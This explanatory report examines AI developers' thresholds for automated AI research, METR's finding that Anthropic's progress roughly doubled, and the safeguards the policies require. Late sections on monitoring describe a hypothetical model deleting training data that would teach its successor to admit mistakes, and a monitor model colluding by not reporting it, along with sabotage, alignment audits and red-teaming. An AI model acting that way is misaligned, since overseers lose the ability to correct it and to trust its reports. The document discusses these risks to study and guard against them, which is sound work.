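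In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another, biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had spent years on the question and had found an answer but not yet published it. Within two days the system ranked the same explanation first. This is a good result, but the system could draw on the team's earlier papers, which contained part of the answer, and the team had already judged the question worth asking.

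AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, improves computer programs. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini models generate changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. The company also has an AI co-mathematician. Like the co-scientist, it is meant to work alongside researchers rather than replace them.

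Google DeepMind treats the safety of these tools mainly as a matter of product design. The co-scientist screens research goals and hypotheses for dangerous uses, and engineers check AlphaEvolve's code before they adopt it. Loss of control hardly arises, because neither system can do much without a person. The company also does not present either tool as a way to solve alignment.

### The autonomy each promise assumes

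The table compares the promises on the five parts of autonomy.

| Part of autonomy | OpenAI's researcher, 2028 | Amodei's country of geniuses | AI co-scientist | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long it runs | Indefinitely, in Pachocki's version | Hours, days or weeks per task | Up to a few days per question | Up to a few days per problem |
| What it decides | Possibly its own research questions | How to do a task, including directing experiments | Which hypotheses look best, for a goal a person sets | How to change a program, for a score a person sets |
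| What it can reach | Not specified, but AI research needs a computing cluster | The internet, laboratory equipment and robots | Scientific literature and specialised tools | The program and its automatic tests |
| How many copies run | A whole laboratory's worth | Millions | A team of agents | Many attempts in parallel |
| Whether it puts results into effect | People are to remain part of the loop | Acts directly, within the limits of trials and regulation | No | No, engineers adopt the code |

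Amodei's system has the most autonomy on nearly every row, although he presented it as a promise about medicine. OpenAI's researcher could come close, but the company has been vague about the most important rows. In particular, OpenAI has not made clear whether the researcher may change the code that trains its successor, which matters more for safety than whether it runs for a week or a month.

### Promise and threshold compared

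OpenAI's framework equates its Critical level with fully automated AI research, and the company promises an automated AI researcher, but the two descriptions differ in three ways. The June version of the promise covers only "a significant fraction" of the research. The Critical level's leading indicator is a "superhuman" agent, whereas OpenAI has not said how good its automated researcher will be. OpenAI also intends its researcher to work under human supervision.

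The difference in quantity may not last. A company whose models do 80 percent of its research may be below the level, but it would have strong commercial reasons to automate the rest. The difference in quality is also smaller than it looks, since OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold increase in pace, not a superhuman agent. Thousands of copies of a merely competent researcher might achieve that increase if they had enough chips.

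OpenAI defines the Critical level by what a model can do, so human supervision doesn't change whether a model reaches it. A model that could do all of the company's research would still have that capability if people approved each step. OpenAI's promise to keep people supervising the research is a safeguard, and it doesn't commit the company to staying below the threshold.

The intern corresponds to the High level, though less closely. OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks a system can complete, and the High level by a system's effect on every researcher in the company. "Intern" suggests someone more junior than the "mid-career research engineer" in the High definition, but a system that can do several days of skilled work could still help every researcher as much as such an engineer would.

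Altman himself linked the promise to the danger in June 2025. He asked what would happen if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", and answered that AI progress would speed up too (Fortune, 2025). He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If the research were AI research, and progress kept up with it, progress would be 10 or 120 times as fast, compared with 5 times in OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI had also put the two ideas side by side in its framework. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) quoted its statement that "we are on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and its warning of a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

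Amodei's country of geniuses would also easily pass Anthropic's replacement test. If the company has 2,000 research scientists and engineers, 200 of the million copies, or one in 5,000, could match their hours by working at ten times human speed. Running those copies would take a tiny share of the company's chips, although their experiments would need many more. Each copy is also, by definition, better than a Nobel Prize winner at programming, mathematics and engineering. A company that built this system to cure cancer would therefore also have built the listed danger, even if it never used the system to improve AI.

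Neither of Google's assistants comes close to the company's automation level. But AlphaEvolve already meets one of the two conditions for the acceleration level, because Google has used it to accelerate AI development. Whether it meets the other depends on how much faster AI progress has become as a result.

### What AlphaEvolve did for Gemini

Google DeepMind reported three uses of AlphaEvolve inside Google that bear on AI development. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It suggested a way to simplify a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chips. It also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself used a version of Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up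 its own training.

The loop is real, but its effect is too small to call substantial. Cutting training time by 1 percent would raise the gain in Anthropic's baseline year from ninefold to about 9.09-fold (9 ÷ 0.99), a pace multiple of roughly 1.005. If all the recovered computing power also went into AI development, the multiple would be about 1.008.

Repeating this kind of speed-up would not achieve much either. If making one piece of code 23 percent faster shortens the whole run by 1 percent, that piece takes up about 5 percent of the run. Even making it infinitely fast would save only that 5 percent, and further gains would have to come from elsewhere. To double its pace of progress without more computing power, a company would need about 219 separate 1 percent savings a year on top of its normal progress, or one every 40 hours.

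Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the time engineers spend on this kind of optimisation from weeks to days. This large productivity gain on one task came with a very small gain in pace.

The breadth of AlphaEvolve's results matters more than their size for judging whether research skill is general. Google DeepMind used the same system for matrix multiplication, data centres and training Gemini, giving it a different program and a different score each time. Anyone who wanted the system for mathematics therefore also got a tool for AI development.

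However, all these problems involve improving an algorithm that a computer can score automatically, so moving from mathematics to Gemini's training code was a small step. AlphaEvolve's success with both doesn't show that a system skilled at planning experiments on mice would be any good at training neural networks.

### The case that research skill is general

A better argument for generality is that a medical AI scientist would have to do the same things as an AI researcher, with different subject matter. It would read papers, form hypotheses, design experiments, write code to analyse the results and decide what to try next. The two jobs also overlap directly, because biologists now rely on neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins and to search for drugs. Improving those networks is AI research, and a medical AI scientist that could not do it would be missing one of the field's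 most useful tools.

Companies also build their AI scientists on general models. Google described the co-scientist as general-purpose, though it had tested the system mainly in biomedicine, and the same Gemini models write software and answer questions about history. In 2024, Anthropic similarly treated skill at AI research as an early warning for other fields.

AI research may even be easier to automate than medical research. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. An AI system can test a change to a small neural network and get a numerical result in an hour, while it may take ten years to learn whether a new drug helps patients. If AI systems improve faster at work that gives quick, measurable feedback, a system good enough to run a medical research programme will probably have become a strong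 AI researcher some time earlier.

Choosing what to work on is the hardest part of research to score in any field. OpenAI's researchers say that its agents still lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central.

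For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These are recollections from a few employees of the company that sells Codex, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They do suggest that taste in research is still scarce. If that taste carries over between fields, a company that trains an AI biologist to have it will also get an AI researcher. If it comes from long experience of a particular subject, companies could build AI biologists for longer without also building AI researchers. Human careers give some support to both possibilities, since physicists have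 often moved into biology and done well, but usually after years of learning the new field.

### The case that a system can be confined to one field

The clearest example of a confined system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its second version solved most of a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was trained on protein sequences and structures, and it can't write code or plan an experiment. Nobody could use it to design a better language model, even by running many copies.

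AlphaFold shows that AI can benefit science without being a general researcher. It isn't an AI scientist, because people still choose the protein, interpret the predicted shape and decide what to do about a disease. Amodei made the same distinction in 2024, when he asked readers to picture AI as a virtual biologist who does everything human biologists do, rather than as a tool for analysing data. Systems that do one step of the research and leave the rest to people are the easiest to confine.

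For a broader system, a company could try to train skill in one field without training it in another. Pachocki's remark about mathematics implies that this is partly possible, since OpenAI could improve its models at mathematics research but has chosen to put other things first. Even within AI research, abilities evidently don't all improve together. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

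However, a model with uneven skills may still be able to do AI research. To make an AI medical scientist bad at AI research, a company would have to withhold knowledge that the model needs for medicine. A company can remove papers on how to make a pathogen more contagious from the training data and still have a useful chemist, but a model trained without programming, statistics and machine learning could not analyse its own experiments. The company could leave out only its private methods for training large models. That would slow the model's AI research, but a very capable model might work out many of those methods.

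The other approach is to limit what the system can access. A drug-discovery system might have a robotic laboratory and a database of compounds, but no access to the company's training code and only enough computing power for its own analyses. It could then do little to speed up AI research, even if it had the ability. But a manager could reassign the system to AI research in an afternoon, and the limits would not apply to anyone who stole the model's weights.

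Whether such a system meets an AI-research threshold depends on which company set the threshold. Google's acceleration level depends on actual use, so a system that only ever worked on drug research would not count. Under OpenAI's Critical level, the same system would count if it was capable of fully automated AI research, even if it had never worked on training code. Anthropic's replacement test also depends on what its models could do, so an AI scientist that the company intended to use only for medicine could meet it.

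## How do companies judge whether the threshold is reached, and has it been?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its AI-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, after eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have declared reaching theirs.

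Companies judge whether the threshold has been reached by combining benchmark scores, staff surveys, counts of the work AI does and trends in ability across successive models, since no single test is enough. This evidence often conflicts, and most of the underlying data is private.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Developers give a model research-engineering tasks that a computer can score, such as making training code run faster. A model that fails most of them can't do a researcher's job, so low scores were once enough to show that a model hadn't reached the threshold. But a model could pass every test and still be a poor researcher, because somebody else chose the problem, defined success and kept the task short.

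Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better.

Scores on such tests tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model with ability *C* solves a task of difficulty *D* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)). If its ability equals the difficulty, it solves 50 percent of such tasks. Two more units of ability bring it to 88 percent, another two to 98 percent, and another two to 99.8 percent. The last gain in ability is as large as the first, but it raises the score by less than two points, which a few faulty questions could hide.

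A company can write harder tests, but a task that takes an expert three weeks is expensive to build and check. The most important research decisions, such as which idea to give a month of computing time, have no known correct answers to grade against.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic also surveys its staff about how they use its models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company relied partly on such a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its other evidence included internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of this evidence was not public.

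In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. It found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That absence is weak evidence about AI research, since a company that had automated its own research might keep quiet about it.

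Sample size matters even when everyone gives the same answer. If all 16 people surveyed from a large staff say that a model could not replace a colleague, up to 17 percent of the whole staff may still think it could (at 95 percent confidence). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would not correct any misjudgment by respondents of what the model can do.

People are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

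Anthropic's staff have nevertheless reported larger and larger gains. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic system card (the report published with a model) in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. The gap suggests that a few very high answers pulled up the mean. wunan did not believe the figures, citing METR's trial.

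By autumn 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This average came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Even a true twelvefold gain could have a modest effect on the pace of progress. In the earlier example of a project split evenly between people and computers, the five weeks of human work would shrink to less than half a week, but the project would still take about 5.4 weeks instead of 10. If half of all progress comes from growth in computing power, the overall pace would be about 1.4 times what it was before.

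### Counting code and tasks

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But Anthropic warns that the increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculations give this result under every standard economic model he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

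A simple formula shows how such an estimate works. Let research output equal *K*^*a* × *W*^(1 − *a*), where *K* is the amount of code, *W* is all the other work and *a* is the weight of coding. If *a* is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If only half of the new code is useful by the old standard, the effective increase in code is fourfold and research grows by a factor of about 1.6, so the estimate depends heavily on code quality. The formula also assumes that more code can partly make up for a shortage of ideas or computer time.

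Anthropic tries to measure AI's role more directly with an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a bias in how Claude judges its own work could affect the result.

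The commentator Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. However, the data cover only six months, and many curves can fit them. The tasks that Claude took over first may also have been the easiest to hand over, in which case the rest will take longer.

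The index can also miss much of what AI contributes. If Claude led 26 percent of the work and that work took no human time, people would have only 74 percent left to do, and all the work would get done 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people rather than by working on its own. The pace of research could therefore double while the index was still low.

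OpenAI's data on agent use shows how long agents can work alone, which a line count or a survey doesn't. People stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. But staff chose which tasks to give to agents, and they are likely to choose ones they expect agents to finish. If they assign much harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate of intervention could stay the same despite the improvement.

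### Asking researchers to judge the result

Another approach is to give agents a whole research question and let experts judge the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

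The study covered only two cases, and researchers may judge harshly when they have already answered the question themselves. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the study tested the judgement that scored tasks leave out, and the agents fell short.

This is evidence against the claim that a model could replace a company's researchers, but not against the claim that it could greatly speed up their research. If agents do weeks of engineering in days while people choose the questions and throw out the bad answers, research can move much faster even though the agents can't be trusted to run a project on their own.

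### The slope of a capability index

Anthropic's pace test is about how fast models are improving, so the most direct evidence is a trend in their abilities. A single benchmark can't show that trend for long, because models soon score near its maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It fits S-shaped curves to the results of many models and gives each model one score for ability. Harder tests still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones.

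Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, and has calculated it for unreleased models too. The rate of progress is the slope of the scores over time. If the scores rise 10 points a year before a certain date and 19 points a year after it, the pace multiple is 1.9.

When a graph shows only a few models, a single jump can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year, but one year it trains a model that scores 8 points above the trend. Its scores rise by 18 points that year, almost double the normal gain, and then go back to rising by 10 points a year.

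Anthropic's public models fit that story fairly well. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. He argues that three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, rule this out. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Their scores kept rising steeply after the jump, which makes them the most important points on the graph, but outsiders can't test any of the three models.

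Other problems would remain even with perfect data. The AECI relies on tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. AI may improve faster at these tasks than at choosing research directions or managing a long project. The AECI's units are also partly a matter of convention, so a 10-point gain among strong models may not make as much practical difference as it did among weak ones.

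### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction" than before. The company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than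 "less than two".

The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but it could have described an estimate of 1.2 equally well. The method was also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

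METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic's threshold marks the point at which the company should have stronger protections, which could come well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

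### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, counts of code, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met with METR's staff often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and it did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

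METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, most METR staff on the project thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

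The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The range runs from a barely noticeable acceleration to well past a doubling, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error in the main estimate.

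The figure is lower when other developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. Or Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly at first, so that a return to the industry's normal rate looks like an acceleration. METR lists Anthropic's low early growth as a reason its estimate might be too high. Other companies' unreleased models could also change the comparison if outsiders could measure them.

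METR gives two other reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have paid too little attention to causes other than AI, and the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further, more of the research was becoming automated, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

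According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. It still depended on Anthropic for the data and much of the help in interpreting it.

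### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published its main conclusions freely but warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

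Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

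His argument is reasonable for the details of a training method, but it doesn't help a reader much in judging whether Anthropic meets its threshold. Under the pace test, AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of a doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. To check both conditions, a reader would need to know what drives the speed-up. Outsiders can examine METR's estimate of the pace much more closely than its estimate of the cause.

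### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, and that growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but did not explain why it had lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

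By October 2026, Anthropic tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The interviews and surveys were consistent with this estimate, but they relied on the same employees who said they were 12 times as productive, and METR called the employees' answers hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of its reasoning for the estimate.

AI has plausibly contributed a lot to Anthropic's progress, but its exact share is hard to establish because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without its models. An experiment could help, such as having some teams work without AI for three months. But a company racing its rivals would probably not accept the delay, and a team that had reorganised its work around AI might become slower than it was before it used AI, so the experiment could overstate AI's contribution.

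### Does a pace of 1.9 meet the threshold?

To reach the threshold, Anthropic's pace must be double its fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and also double the rate it would have today without AI. METR's figures allow a rough calculation for the second comparison.

If Anthropic's earlier rate of progress is set at 1, its current rate is 1.9, an acceleration of 0.9. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, or 0.72, the current rate without AI's contribution would be 1.18. The actual rate is only about 1.6 times that.

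| Current rate (earlier rate = 1) | AI's share of the acceleration | Rate without AI | Current rate ÷ rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.36 | 2.1 |

At a share of 80 percent, the current rate would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double the rate without AI. METR's confidence interval barely includes 2.7. By this calculation, Anthropic had probably not yet observed a sufficient doubling in October, but it was close.

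The calculation assumes that causes add up, which they may not. If a new training method would have been useless without AI to run the experiments, any division of credit between them is arbitrary. METR's estimates are also too uncertain to settle a question that depends on the difference between 1.6 and 2.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded instead that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version. She compared the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On that comparison, 1.9 is nearly enough to reach the threshold, and METR's rounded figure of 2 is exactly enough. She also noted that the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

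Expectation matters here because the acceleration may continue. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months. It also found signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. If these findings hold, a company with an acceleration of 1.6 or 1.9 in October could reasonably expect to pass 2 with its next models.

But METR was not confident about bottlenecks. Its view of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year if the acceleration compounds, but METR's data does not show that it will compound.

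### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic changed its public position within about two weeks that autumn. When it filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. In an amendment on 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold.

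The change from "imminently" to "met" took eight days. The timing suggests that METR's report, or the work Anthropic did for it, influenced the decision. Companies also have a strong reason to be careful in a prospectus, because investors can sue over misleading statements. If Anthropic's staff expected a doubling, it would have been risky to keep describing the threshold as something that might happen.

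The pace test is the only one Anthropic could have met. Its models could not replace all its research staff, because AI still mainly assisted them. McCandlish, summarising METR's view, wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The finding is therefore a forecast by the company with the most information, which has not published enough detail for anyone else to check it. METR's evidence makes the forecast credible, but the filing is not proof that progress had already doubled or that Claude could now do AI research without people.

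In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model itself had not met the threshold, which supports this narrow reading. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace and where it stands under its policy. The report would be most useful if it included the forecast details missing from the filing and the share of the acceleration that Anthropic credits to AI.

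### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, in effect denying that it had reached its Critical level. The lagging indicator for that level requires a fivefold speedup in AI progress sustained for several months, well above anything METR found at Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether a model has reached the High level. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI placed that model below High for AI self-improvement. Since then it has released GPT-6 Astra and announced its automated research intern. The level depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers. The company's figures on how often agents succeed and how often people step in don't show how much more research its staff complete as a result, so a model could produce those figures whether or not it had reached High.

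Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's thresholds for machine-learning research. That finding is a year old and is only weak evidence about Google's newer models.

Outsiders can say less about either company than about Anthropic. METR has tested models from OpenAI and other developers for years, but its eleven-week assessment covered only Anthropic. Testing a released model can't show how fast a company is improving its unreleased models, and those were the models that revealed the acceleration at Anthropic.

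## What safeguards do the frameworks require at the threshold?

OpenAI has promised to halt development at its Critical level for AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has no automatic halt. It mainly commits the company to explaining its decisions in public and, in some cases, letting outsiders check them. It also includes plans for better security, monitoring and alignment testing. Google recommends a level of security for each of its thresholds and reviews a safety case before widely using a model that reaches one.

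These promises vary in strength. OpenAI's halt is a firm commitment. Much of what Anthropic lists is a plan it may revise. Its strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow them alone.

### Security levels

Anthropic and Google grade protection of model weights by which attackers it should stop. Both refer to a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from RAND, an American research institute. At SL3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. If a state learned that a company had automated AI research, it might well make stealing the weights a top priority, so even SL4 could be insufficient.

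### What Anthropic required in 2025

Anthropic used to attach a fixed set of safeguards to each capability threshold. At AI R&D-4, the level of a junior researcher, version 2.2 of its policy required security at the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and an "affirmative case" about misalignment. At AI R&D-5, the level of dramatic acceleration, it required at least ASL-4 security, which had to protect the model weights from states, and Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security.

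ASL-3 security was aimed mostly at attackers less capable than a determined state. In October 2024 Anthropic gave a non-binding description of the controls it had in mind. More than one person would have to authorise temporary access to the weights, employees' computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The company later excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, partly because it thought the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by AI systems, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

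The safeguard against that sabotage was the affirmative case, in which Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. This safety case about misalignment puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a company that relies on tests alone can say only that it looked for danger and found none.

Anthropic never formally had to make an affirmative case for Claude Opus 4.6, because it judged that model to be below AI R&D-4. But it no longer wanted to rely on that judgement alone. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It therefore did much of the work needed for an affirmative case before its policy required one.

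Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic withdrew that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### What Anthropic now plans and recommends

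For each danger, the rewritten policy lists the measures that Anthropic expects to achieve whatever other companies do. A second list has the measures it thinks every frontier developer should take, though the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the recommendations for automated AI research, a developer should make strong arguments for three claims. The first is that using the model or stealing its weights would not make any outsider, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the same holds for insiders. The third is that the models themselves have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe for some other reason. Anthropic thinks the first argument would probably require security of roughly SL4.

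In 2025, Anthropic required security against state attackers before it could have a model that dramatically accelerated research. That standard now appears only among the recommendations, and the company itself promises research that might lead to it.

Anthropic's "moonshot R&D for security" projects explore unconventional ways to protect models against the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the projects and replaced its goal of starting them with more detailed goals for carrying them out. Anthropic promises in its policy to fund and complete them, but they could still fail to find a defence that works.

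Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the constitution, the company's published description of how Claude should behave. Suppose a model assigned to clean up training data also deletes the examples that would teach its successor to admit mistakes. The log would record the deletion, and another model could compare it with the constitution and alert staff. This works only if the log covers the right activity and the second model can be trusted. If both models picked up the same aim in training, the second might not report the deletion.

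Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments. The company would study Claude's behaviour, look for the causes inside the model (interpretability) and try to defeat its own auditing methods. For example, it could plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether the auditors find it.

The last technical plan concerns red-teaming, in which people or models attack safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic wanted its internal team to find more ways around its deployment safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system whose results it compared with those of bounties run between April and September. However, the goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons,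 so meeting it does little to address the risks of a model that helps Anthropic's staff build the next one.

Anthropic calls its roadmap goals ambitious but "not hard commitments". It says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken goals just because it is failing to meet them.

### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic's disclosure commitments are more precise. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already covered, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. In each report, the company must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations for that threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

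Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Each section must go to at least one reviewer, though not necessarily the same one, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the omissions from the public version were reasonable. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve them.

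A reviewer can publish criticism but can't block a model. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust only if a large part of their argument is that competitors would create similar risks anyway.

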